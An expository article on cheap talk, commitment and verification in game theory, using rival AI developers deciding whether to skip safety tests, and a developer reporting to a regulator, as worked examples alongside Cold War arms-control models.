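# Cheap talk and commitment in negotiations over verification and safety testing

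## Background: talk, promises and binding procedures

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, cheap talk is any statement that requires no sacrifice, binds no one and that nobody can check at the time. A party makes a commitment by visibly giving up the freedom to choose differently later. Both are common where rivals negotiate over inspections or safety tests. A government declares that it has no hidden weapons, or a company declares that its product is safe, and the other side has to decide how much to believe. Sometimes the parties stop arguing and let a vote, a lottery or an arbitrator settle the matter. The theory of these situations goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, and a good part of it grew out of Cold War arms control.

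### Two rivals and a test

Suppose two companies, A and B, develop powerful AI systems (the example also works for two states with missiles). Each can put a system through months of safety tests before release, or secretly skip most of them. An accident at either company would hurt both, so both do better if both test than if neither does. But a company that skips most of the tests while its rival does them gains a lead. The invented numbers below show what a company gets in each case.

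| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 0 |
| Company skips, unseen | 4 | 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that we look for equilibria because, if everyone believed any other prediction, at least one party would prefer to act differently and the prediction would fail. The prediction that both companies will test fails in this way, because a company that expects its rival to test gets 4 by skipping and only 3 by testing. In the only equilibrium, both skip and get 1 each.

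Verification means finding out, by inspection, monitoring or testing, whether a party does what it agreed to do. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and the rival then stops testing too, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. The average payoff from cheating on an honest rival is then 4 − 3p, which is lower than the payoff from honesty when p is above one third. The companies can therefore bargain over how many inspections to hold and what to inspect. Because inspectors also see trade secrets, even an honest company may want few inspections.

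Each company has private information, meaning things it knows and the other does not, such as what an inspection would cost it, how safe its system is and what it intends. Intentions alone can make the arrangement fail. Suppose some companies, which we will call cautious, fear an accident so much that a stolen lead is worth only 2 to them. The others are opportunistic. A cautious company wants to test if its rival tests (3 against 2) and to skip if its rival skips (1 against 0). Two cautious companies that recognised each other would therefore have two equilibria, a good one in which both test and a bad one in which both skip. Myerson describes a similar game, the stag hunt, and points out that equally rational people can be stuck in the bad equilibrium because each expects it of the other.

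Without the inspectors, a cautious A may be unsure whether B will test. If A thinks that B will test with probability q, testing is worth 3q to A and skipping is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so A tests only if q is at least one half. If each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is cautious, both skip, even when both are in fact cautious and would have been happy to test. The mathematician Sylvain Sorin notes in his review of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that cooperation can be possible and better for both sides and still not occur in equilibrium, because of incomplete information, lack of trust and the possibility of cheating.

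Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, argued that a Soviet Union determined to gain superiority could rationally sign some arms agreements with adequate inspection, provided that part of its existing force was becoming superfluous anyway. Inspection would show that it was complying but not why, so the United States could still mistake its purpose.

### Words and evidence

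A cannot convince B that it is cautious just by saying so, because both an opportunistic A and a cautious A want B to test. If B tests, an opportunistic A gets 4 instead of 1, and a cautious A gets 3 instead of 0 if it also tests, or 2 instead of 1 if it skips. Both kinds of company will therefore say whatever makes B most likely to test, and B learns nothing from hearing it. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores messages because they carry no information, and the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully because they are ignored.

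A game that adds only cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, but it may also have an informative one. The example has no informative equilibrium because both kinds of company want the same response. When different kinds want different responses, what a company says can help reveal which kind it is. How much it reveals depends largely on the bias, b, which is the gap between the action the informed party wants and the action the decision-maker would want with the same knowledge. If A wants five inspections given the state of its own system, and B would want six if it knew everything A knows, the bias is one inspection.

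Evidence differs from talk because a party can withhold it but cannot forge it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. For example, a reputable doctor can vouch for a person's health, and a firm can prove its costs with audited books. An authentic test result is evidence in this sense. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, makes the same distinction formally. Under cheap talk, the informed party can send any signal and so can lie. In models with "certifiable" information, it cannot lie but can still hide part of what it knows, so B has to decide what to infer when A does not show a result. Evidence also differs from verification, because A hands over evidence, whereas in verification B or an inspector goes and looks.

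### Binding oneself to a position or to a procedure

"I will accept no fewer than seven inspections" and "we will accept what the vote decides" both sound like commitments. They have different purposes and fail in different ways, though people often discuss them as if they were the same.

In the classic account of commitment to a position, Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" doesn't help the buyer if the seller knows he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove it. A seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than keep the house then has to take the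 offer.

The same thing can happen with inspections. Suppose A prefers any agreement with four or more inspections a year to no agreement, and B prefers any agreement with eight or fewer. Both would then accept any number from four to eight, though A wants more inspections than B does. If A can visibly make itself unable to sign for fewer than seven, B must choose between seven and no agreement, and picks seven. But if B has meanwhile committed itself to no more than five, there is no agreement, even though both prefer any number in the shared range to failure. In Schelling's version, two bargainers post binding offers by letter, the letters cross, and no sale takes place.

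He also saw how hard it is to tell a commitment from a bluff. A government's negotiators may make public statements so that opinion at home will punish any concession. If that works, and the other side sees that it works, the statement has become a commitment. The same words are cheap talk when spoken in a closed room by someone who loses nothing by taking them back. Whether a statement commits the speaker therefore depends mostly on what he would lose by retreating and whether the other side knows it. That loss can sometimes be reduced. In the example of the house, the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. In Dutta's (2024) formal model, which builds on Schelling's essay, the ability to commit depends on the demands themselves. In equilibrium the parties either agree at once on compatible demands, or make incompatible ones and lose time before one of them concedes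 at a loss. Theorists call it a war of attrition when each side suffers losses while waiting for the other to give in.

Parties that commit to a procedure leave the number open and agree in advance on a rule, here called a fixed procedure, that will produce the decision without further bargaining. A and B might draw one of the numbers from four to eight at random. The average is six, neither side knows beforehand what it will get, and an agreement is certain. They might instead submit to arbitration, in which a third party hears the sides and makes a binding decision. In mediation, which is weaker, the third party hears the sides in private and makes a recommendation that they may reject. A larger group may use a vote. Under a unanimity rule each party holds a veto, so the bargaining goes on much as before. A qualified majority, more than half of the votes but fewer than all, can overrule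 a holdout.

A party that binds itself to a position knows what outcome it wants and hopes to move the other side towards it. Binding itself to a procedure means committing before it knows the outcome, usually on condition that the other side does the same. Once the outcome is known, the losing party has to accept it, and private information makes this harder. If A's true minimum was six and it never said so, a draw of four gives it an agreement that it likes less than having none, and it will look for a way out. The procedure helps only if leaving is impossible or would be worse for the losing party than staying.

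One party can also bind itself to a procedure unilaterally. In the theory of inspections, this is called leadership. The inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that this idea applies naturally to inspection problems.

### The Cold War origins of the theory

Schelling's essay came first, and it became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson credits Schelling's work, above all this book, with turning the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten towards commitment and information, problems that the game theory of the 1950s had largely assumed away. Harsanyi developed the theory of games with incomplete information in 1967–68.

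Technical doubts about verifying compliance were one of the difficulties in the nuclear test ban talks that began in 1958, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). At the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) modelled this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector may examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that could be secret explosions, and must allow for a rival who tampers with the sample to lower the chance of detection. Models of this type are called inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates their first phase, which centred on a test ban, to roughly 1961–1968.

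A separate line of work started from the disarmament negotiations in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union met repeatedly to discuss cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Neither knew how many weapons the other had, and, as Robert Aumann's foreword to *Repeated Games* (2015) points out, what mattered was how many weapons each side kept, not how many it destroyed. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm whose team included Harsanyi and Selten. Aumann and Michael Maschler, joined later by Richard Stearns, studied whether one side could learn about its opponent's arsenal from the opponent's tactics in earlier rounds. Their reports of 1966–68 circulated only in hard-to-find copies until *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann 1995), the book Sorin reviewed, collected them.

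In a repeated game with incomplete information, the parties play the same game round after round, and at least one of them does not know exactly which game it is. The main lesson, as Aumann summarized it in an interview (Hart (2006), *An interview with Robert Aumann*), is that in the long run a party can use its information only to the extent that it is willing to reveal it.

Forges gives a numerical example of this. Two situations are equally likely, and only one party knows which one holds. In each round, that party chooses between two moves, one fitting each situation. Its opponent has three replies. With the first, the opponent loses 2 in situation 1 and nothing in situation 2. The second reverses these losses. With the third, the opponent loses 1 if the informed party's move fits the situation and gains 1 if it does not. The informed party wins whatever the opponent loses.

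If they play once, the informed party makes the fitting move and expects to win 1. If they play forever, the same policy reveals the secret in the first round, and the opponent then picks the reply that holds the informed party to 0 in every later round. Ignoring the secret also yields an average of 0, because the opponent then uses the third reply. The best policy reveals the secret only partly. In the first round, the informed party makes the fitting move with probability ¾ and the misleading one with probability ¼, and it repeats that move in every later round. The opponent then assigns probability ¾ to the situation that the move suggests, and none of its replies can hold the informed party below ½ per round.

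Opening moves in such a game can serve as cheap talk because the first few rounds don't affect a payoff averaged over endless rounds. The 1968 report by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns considered parties whose interests are not wholly opposed, so that one may want the other to know something. It found that for signals to be honest, a party that sometimes sends one message and sometimes another in the same situation must do equally well with either. Forges shows that when the informed party's moves don't directly affect anyone's payoff, this construction has the same outcomes as the basic model of cheap talk, in which an informed party sends one message with no direct effect on payoffs and a listener then decides.

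The same report contains a fixed procedure that needs no outside official, the jointly controlled lottery. Both parties choose 1 or 2 at the same moment. They follow one plan if the choices match and another if they don't. As long as one party chooses by a fair coin, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does, so neither can rig the draw alone. Whether both will obey the result is less certain. In the 1968 theory they do, because each plan is already an equilibrium. If the parties instead drew the number of inspections at random, the result would not be guaranteed to be an equilibrium, so they might not obey it.

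### Three questions

When A says its system is safe, B's estimate of the danger may improve, but B learns nothing if any company in A's place would say the same. Whether the statement is informative depends on what A would gain by being believed, which B may not know either.

In Schelling's example, the buyer gains up to $4,000 by binding himself, all of it at the seller's expense. If two people bind themselves at the same time, both may end up with nothing. A commitment to let inspectors in could instead benefit both sides, if it still holds when the inspectors find something.

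A party that agrees to a fixed procedure, such as a vote, a draw or arbitration, gives up the chance to hold out for more. To agree, it needs some reason to expect that the procedure will leave it better off than continued bargaining would, and that its rival will comply if the rival loses.

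## When a costless statement from an informed party carries information

The two companies could not inform each other because a cautious company and an opportunistic one wanted the same response from the rival. Schelling noted in 1960 that talk has very different effects when interests coincide than when they conflict. According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), the cases in between prompted the standard model of cheap talk, published in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

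### The model

Suppose a full safety programme for a new AI system takes 100 days of tests, and a regulator decides what share of it the developer may skip. Only the developer knows how much testing the system needs. Let the state, s, be the share the regulator would let the developer skip if the regulator knew what the developer knows. At s = 0 the system needs all 100 days, and at s = 1 it needs none. The regulator initially considers every value of s from 0 to 1 equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the regulator then chooses y, the share the developer may skip.

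The regulator's loss is (y − s)², so it wants y to equal s. The developer's loss is (y − s − b)², so it wants to skip b more than the regulator would allow. If b is 0.05, a developer whose system can safely skip 30 days wants to skip 35. It does not want to skip all 100 days, perhaps because it also fears an accident, and this shared interest makes it possible for its statements to carry information.

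Neither side can commit itself. The developer can say anything, whatever the true state, and has no test result to show. The regulator hears the message and then does whatever seems best.

### Why the developer reveals only a range

The developer would not report the exact number honestly. If the regulator believed every number, a developer with 30 days to spare would say 35. If the regulator learned to subtract 5, the developer would say 40. Any larger correction would lead the developer to exaggerate more, so no amount of exaggeration would be stable.

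A biased developer may still tell the truth if the possible states are far enough apart. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. A developer in state 0 ends up 3/16 from what it wants if it tells the truth, but only 1/16 away if it claims to be in state ¼, so it lies. With a bias below ⅛, half the distance between neighbouring states, even the smallest lie would overshoot by more than the truth falls short, so the developer does better to tell the truth. When the state can take any value, the developer can always exaggerate slightly, so full honesty is impossible for any bias above zero.

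The developer can still be honest, but only vaguely. Suppose the developer has only a few messages, each of which leads the regulator to a different y. The developer picks the message whose y is closest to s + b. Developers with higher states therefore choose messages that lead to a higher y, so each message corresponds to an interval of states. The regulator knows only the interval, so it chooses the midpoint.

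The widths of the intervals follow from the developer at the boundary between two of them. Let the boundary be at c, with an interval of width w below it and one of width v above it. The two responses are c − w/2 and c + v/2. A developer exactly at c must be indifferent between them, or others close to it would switch messages. What it wants, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

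c + b = c + (v − w)/4, which gives v = w + 4b.

Each interval is 4b wider than the one before it. With N intervals, the first of width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. The first interval has a positive width only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so the bias limits the number of intervals.

With b = 0.05, at most three intervals are possible, because 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1 but 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The three intervals have widths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467. With b = 0.2, at most two intervals are possible, with a cut at 0.1.

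If the regulator learns only that the state lies in an interval of width w, its average squared error is w²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability w, so for b = 0.2 the expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.0608, compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, when the regulator learns nothing.

| Bias | Days the system can skip, as the developer reports it | Days the regulator allows | Regulator's expected loss |
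|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 | 7, 30 or 73 | 0.0159 |
| 0.2 | 0–10 or 10–100 | 5 or 55 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing informative | 50 | 0.0833 |

The developer is most precise when it admits that its system needs a lot of testing. A claim that the system is fairly safe covers a wide range of cases, because developers with less safe systems would copy a more precise claim.

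Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions than squared losses and equally likely states. The state must still be a single number, both sides must want a higher action when the state is higher, and the actions they want must always differ by at least some minimum amount. Any two responses that occur in equilibrium are then further apart than that minimum, so only finitely many can occur.

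The developer also loses from its own lack of credibility. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that in the squared-loss model the developer's expected loss is always the regulator's plus b². Before it learns the state, the developer therefore wants the regulator to be as well informed as possible. Once it knows the state, it may prefer a less informed regulator. With b = 0.2, for example, a developer whose system can skip 30 days wants to skip 50. A regulator who learned nothing would allow 50, while in the informative equilibrium the regulator allows 55.

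### Which equilibrium to expect

There is also a babbling equilibrium, however small the bias, in which the regulator allows 50 days whatever it hears, and there is an equilibrium with each number of intervals up to the maximum. Wolitzky mentions that Crawford and Sobel's proof of the latter contained an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019. With b = 0.05, the regulator's expected loss is 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0233 with two and 0.0159 with three.

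Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the equilibrium with the most intervals. Both sides prefer it before the informed party learns its information, but this preference alone doesn't explain how they would move to it from a babbling equilibrium.

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, started from the fact that people already share a language, so a regulator who hears an unexpected sentence still understands it and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell called such an unused message a neologism, according to *Meaning and credibility in the lab* (2018), which reports an experiment on this idea. A neologism is credible if the developers it describes, and no others, would gain if the regulator believed it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

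If b = 0.2 and both sides babble, the regulator allows 50 days. Suppose a developer then announces, "My system can skip at most 6.7 days." A regulator that believes this will allow about 3 days instead. A developer whose system can skip exactly 6.7 days wants 26.7, which is halfway between those two amounts, so developers below the 6.7-day limit gain from the announcement and those above it lose. The announcement is therefore credible, and babbling fails the test.

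The informative equilibrium also fails Farrell's test. In it, the regulator allows most developers 55 days. Suppose a developer could announce, "My system can skip at least 43 days," and a regulator who believed this would allow about 72. Developers above 43.3 days, and only those, would prefer 72 to 55. But if they all made the announcement, the regulator would infer that developers still using the old message were below 43.3, and would allow them only about 27 days. A developer at 35 days, who wants 55, would then make the announcement falsely, because 72 is closer to 55 than 27 is. *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty*, a survey, reports Farrell's result that no equilibrium of the model with squared losses and equally likely states is neologism-proof. His test is therefore too strict to choose between the model's equilibria.

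A less demanding test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which Wolitzky describes, allows only one surprising announcement, "My system needs every test." The regulator can reasonably believe this because the developer is biased toward skipping tests. With b = 0.05, a developer in state 0 wants to skip 5 days. If it confesses, it skips none. It would skip 50 days under babbling and 20 with two intervals, both further from what it wants, so it would rather confess. With three intervals it skips about 7 days and is content to keep to the usual messages. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test. Chen, Kartik and Sobel also derive the test from a small chance that the developer is honest and the regulator credulous, or from a small cost of lying, provided that higher states lead to higher messages and higher messages to higher responses.

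*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also requires strategies to be monotonic in this way. It shows that, under a standard regularity condition, one equilibrium survives when the players repeatedly discard dominated strategies, and that a process in which each side keeps adjusting to the other leads to the same equilibrium. The case for expecting informative talk is therefore fairly good where words keep their ordinary order, so that "safer" never comes to mean "less safe". It is weaker where the parties don't share a language. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) builds the pre-existing language into the definition of equilibrium and finds that predictions depend on how far the parties share it.

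### Longer conversations

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. The regulator has no information of its own, but it can contribute by randomizing its messages.

Krishna and Morgan found a simple example in 2004, which Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) describe in *Straight Talk*. With b = 0.3, a single message conveys nothing. Solving Krishna and Morgan's conditions for this bias gives, among others, the following equilibrium, in rounded numbers:

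1. The developer says whether its system is ordinary, meaning that it can skip between 3 and 98 days, or extreme, meaning fewer than 3 or more than 98. If it says "ordinary", the regulator allows 51 days and the conversation ends.
2. If it says "extreme", the two sides hold a jointly controlled lottery. At the same moment, each names a whole number from 1 to 100. They add the numbers and look at the last two digits of the sum. If these are between 00 and 71, the conversation ends. The regulator doesn't know which extreme it faces and allows 39 days.
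3. If the digits are between 72 and 99, the developer says which extreme it meant, and the regulator allows 2 days or 99.

Suppose a developer's system can skip 60 days, but the developer wants to skip 90. It would like to be mistaken for a developer whose system can skip 99. To do that, it must first say "extreme", which gives it a 72% chance of getting only 39 days when it could have had 51 for certain. Lying would let it skip more days on average (56), but large misses count heavily when losses are squared, so it tells the truth.

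The lottery has to be joint because both sides would like to rig it. The regulator always wants more information revealed, and so does a developer at the top extreme. As in the simpler lottery with 1 and 2, if either side chooses at random, the other cannot rig the result.

After an ending draw, the regulator could ask which extreme it was, but babbling is always an equilibrium, so both sides can treat anything said after that point as meaningless. This is the weakest part of the construction, since a regulator with a real question and a developer who wants to answer it may find it hard to stop talking. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* assumes a listener who cannot cut off communication and defines a version of neologism-proofness for that case.

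In the example, the regulator's expected loss falls only slightly, from 0.0833 to about 0.0793. But in Krishna and Morgan's equilibria, talk can be informative up to a bias of 1/√8 (about 0.354), compared with 0.25 for a single message. Chen and colleagues show that for biases between ⅛ and 1/√8, every additional round improves the best equilibrium of a certain kind. For smaller biases, two rounds are enough, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that even a mediator could not do better. Parties whose interests are closer may therefore need fewer rounds of talk than parties whose interests are further apart.

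Forges found a more extreme case in 1990, in which an employer talks with a job applicant who knows which mix of tasks he likes. Whatever his tastes, the applicant does much better if the conversation has no fixed deadline than if it must end after an agreed number of rounds.

These results require both sides to speak at the same moment, rather than take turns, and to understand the lottery in the same way. Aumann and Hart's general theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not formally cover Crawford and Sobel's model. Chen and colleagues cover that model, but only with squared losses and equally likely states, and only for conversations in which at most one of the two possible messages in each round leads to further talk.

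In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015), the regulator chooses a test in each of several rounds. Only the developer sees the result, which it reports in a costless message before the regulator chooses the next test. Ivanov constructs a sequence of tests that refines the developer's knowledge step by step while keeping its reports honest in every round. This requires the developer to depend on the tests for its knowledge. If it already knew the state, the original model would apply.

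### Several issues at once

Talk can also be informative when it concerns more than one thing. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller knows what each is worth to the buyer and only wants to make a sale. The two values and the buyer's benefit from buying nothing are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth ½ and buys with probability ½. Praising both goods would not help, because every seller would do it. But the seller can say which good is better. The better of the two is worth ⅔ on average, so the buyer buys with probability ⅔, and both sides are better off. The seller has no reason to lie, since recommending either good is equally likely to produce a sale.

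A developer that wants as little testing as possible, whatever the state of its system, might still tell a regulator whether cyberattacks or biological misuse should get more of the tests.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an informative equilibrium of this type exists very generally. Suppose the possible states are points in a square, with one direction for each issue, and a line through the middle divides the square in two. The developer says which side the true state is on, and the regulator responds with the average of that side. If the developer prefers the response to one side, rotating the line gradually through half a circle swaps the two sides and so reverses the preference. At some angle in between, the developer must be indifferent between the two responses and so has no reason to lie.

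The theorem requires at least two dimensions, a regulator whose best action is its average estimate of the state, and a developer whose preferences over the regulator's actions don't depend on the state. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is. The developer is honest only because it is exactly indifferent. If biological tests cost the developer slightly more than cyber tests, and the regulator didn't know by how much, this difference would probably determine what the developer said.

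Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, finds a stronger reason for honesty in a model of two states in a crisis. The first state makes demands, the second decides what to concede, and the first then decides whether to go to war. If they disagree about only one issue, nothing the first state says makes a concession more likely. If they disagree about two, the first state can make its threat over one issue credible by admitting that the other is unimportant.

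In Trager's example, peace with everything it wants is worth 50 to either state, and war is worth 20. Losing an issue lowers the threatening state's payoff by 35 if it considers the issue important and by 5 if it doesn't. For the threatened state, the reductions are 15 and 5. Each state considers each issue important with probability 60%, and only it knows which ones. In one equilibrium, if only one of the two issues is important to the threatening state, it says which one, and the threatened state concedes that issue and keeps the other. If both or neither are important to the threatening state, it says that both are. The threatened state then concedes both with probability 64% and otherwise concedes nothing.

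A state that cares only about the first issue gets a payoff of 45 by admitting it. If it claimed to care about both, it would have a 64% chance of getting everything (worth 50) and a 36% chance of war (worth 20), for an average of 39.2, so it prefers to tell the truth. A state that cares about neither issue bluffs, because it can back down without fighting. It averages 46.4 by claiming to care about both and would get 45 by claiming to care about one.

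Even with this bluffing, the words change beliefs a lot. When the threatening state says that only the first issue matters, the other state's estimate of the probability that the threatening state would fight over that issue rises from 60% to 100%. When the threatening state says that both issues matter, the estimated probability that it would fight unless it gets both rises from 36% to 69%.

Trager opens with the 1961 Vienna meeting, where Kennedy told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos." The two governments were still negotiating over Laos, but Kennedy wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. The episode illustrates Trager's argument but doesn't test it, since Kennedy had other ways to show resolve.

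Unlike Chakraborty and Harbaugh, Trager lets both sides have private information and take actions that affect each other, and his threatening state cares which issue it wins. His model assumes that each issue is either important or unimportant, independently of the other. The threatening state would fight over an important issue but, if both were unimportant, would rather give up both than go to war. Exaggerating a demand carries no direct penalty, but it raises the risk of war.

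## When rivals' promises to each other carry information

In most of the models so far, one side had private information and the other made the decision. When rivals negotiate over safety tests or weapons, each can usually promise to hold back and then decide for itself whether to keep the promise. Each wants to know what the other will do, which may depend on whether the other expects to be believed.

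### Promises to cooperate

In the first example, each company did better by skipping the tests whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to test, that doesn't change either company's best choice. A still does better by skipping, and so does B, even if B believes the promise.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguish two properties that make a statement of intent believable. A statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out when she expects the listener to believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement has both properties. A promise to test has neither property when the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma.

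Aumann described a game in 1990 in which a promise has only one of them. Farrell and Rabin present it as a story about two hunters, but the payoffs fit the companies equally well (A's payoff comes first):

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A skips | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

As with the two cautious companies, mutual testing and mutual skipping are both equilibria, and mutual testing is better for both sides. A's promise to test is self-committing, because if A expects B to believe it and test, A gets 9 by testing and 8 by skipping. But the promise is not self-signalling, because A wants B to test even if A plans to skip, since it then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in this game "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

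A might persuade B to test and then skip, even though A would do better if both tested, because testing is risky. If B tests with probability q, A gets 9q by testing and 8q + 7(1 − q) by skipping, so A should test only if q is at least ⅞. Suppose A thinks its promise will raise the chance that B tests from 50% to 80%. A will make the promise because doing so raises its payoff from skipping from 7.5 to 7.8. It will then skip, because testing would give it only 7.2. If A were confident enough that B would test, it would make the same promise and keep it.

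Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in bringing about cooperation. They compare the game to two competing firms, where one says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms will meet again and can punish cheating, the proposal is self-committing. It need not be self-signalling, since a firm that plans to cheat also gains if its rival cuts output first. Yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law. They add that the proposal would be self-signalling if the punishment left a firm that cheated worse off than if the firms had never cooperated.

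This reply is a conjecture about how people behave, and it doesn't refute Aumann's logic. That logic depends on the difference between 8 and 7, because a company that got 7 from skipping whatever its rival did would have no reason to lie. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports experimental support for the idea that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers that the other make a particular choice.

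Two speakers can also contradict each other. Suppose both companies want a common test standard, but each prefers its own. If both name A's standard, they will probably adopt it, because neither then wants to depart from it. If each names its own, they haven't agreed on a standard. Farrell and Rabin note that such disputes can use up much of the gain from coordinating, but they also cite a 1994 result of Rabin's that limits the loss. With enough rounds of talk, each party can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always let the other choose.

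### How a small fear can cause a certain arms race

In Aumann's game, both sides know all the payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, examine what happens when they don't. Two states decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons, with these payoffs for each:

| | Other state arms | Other state does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | −c | µ − c |
| Does not arm | −d | 0 |

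Here d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, and µ is the gain from being the only one with the new weapons. The cost of arming, c, is private information. It can include political and moral costs as well as money, and a state with a low c is more inclined to arm.

Suppose, for example, that d is 100, µ is 1, and each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. A state will arm whatever it expects its rival to do if its cost is below 1, which is true of only 2% of possible states. All the others would prefer that nobody armed.

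But a state that expects its rival to arm with probability p should arm itself if c is below (1 − p)µ + pd. The fear then spreads as follows:

1. Every state knows that its rival will arm with a probability of at least 2%. Arming is therefore best for any state with a cost below 2.98, which is 6% of states.
2. If 6% will arm, arming is best for any state with a cost below 6.9, which is 14% of states.
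3. The same reasoning raises the share to 29%, then to 60% and finally to 100%.

An arms race is therefore certain, even though both states very probably prefer peace. Schelling described the same logic in 1960 with a householder and a burglar who both have guns. They would rather part peacefully, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Baliga and Sjöström give an exact condition for this result. Let F(c) be the probability that a state's cost is c or less. If F(c)d is at least c for every possible cost, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however small µ is. In the example, F(c)d is 2c, so the condition holds. If states with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails, and for a small µ there is also an equilibrium in which states sometimes stay unarmed. Fear also spreads only if each state is uncertain about the other's cost. If everyone knew one state's cost,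 and it was not very low, peace would again be possible.

### Who admits to being a hawk

Suppose that each state can first announce that it is a "dove" or a "hawk". In the most obvious arrangement, states with low arming costs would say "hawk" and the rest would say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is still certain under this arrangement. A state that admitted to being a hawk would provoke its rival to arm, so the toughest states would rather claim to be doves.

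They found a different equilibrium, in which the toughest and the most peaceful states both say "dove" and only those in between say "hawk". Solving their equations for the example gives these groups:

| Type | Cost of arming | Share of states | Says | Then arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 4.2 | 8% | "dove" | always |
| Fairly tough | 4.2 to 13 | 18% | "hawk" | unless the other also says "hawk" |
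| Normal | above 13 | 74% | "dove" | only if the other says "hawk" |

Each type has its own reason for saying what it does:

- A very tough state with a cost of 2 wants its rival unarmed. It loses 1.3 on average by posing as a dove and arming, compared with 1.6 if it says "hawk".
- A fairly tough state with a cost of 8 mainly wants to know what its rival will do. If it says "hawk", it will always match the other side's choice, and it loses 6.6 on average. If it said "dove" and trusted other doves, it would sometimes meet a very tough state unarmed, and would lose 9.8. If it said "dove" and armed every time, it would lose 7.3.
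- A normal state with a cost of 30 loses 13.7 by saying "dove" and 24.7 by saying "hawk", because hawks get into more arms races.

The word "dove" is not reassuring by itself. Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves, the probability that a self-declared dove is very tough rises from 8% to 10%. Normal states can still trust doves, because at a 10% risk arming is best only for states whose cost of arming is below about 11, and every normal state's cost is above 13. Without talk, the fairly tough states would arm out of fear, and the normal states would then arm out of fear of them. Talk removes the fairly tough states from the group that says "dove", so a normal state facing a self-declared dove no longer has to fear that it is one of them.

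Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of an arms race in this equilibrium approaches zero as µ does. Their proof assumes that F is a smooth function of a certain kind, that the two states' costs are independent and that no state's cost exceeds d. In the example, µ has to be very small for peace to be nearly certain. The next table shows the results for µ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, rounded to whole percentages. Without talk, both states would arm in every case.

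| States that arm whatever they expect | Neither arms | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| 0.2% | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.02% | 95% | 3% | 3% |

When only one state arms, a very tough state has deceived a normal one. Any equilibrium in which talk helps must allow such deception, because a state determined to arm will never reveal it. The model also has a second informative equilibrium, in which peace occurs only about half the time when µ is very small, and, as always, a babbling equilibrium. It doesn't explain how two governments would settle on the best of these. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk is useless.

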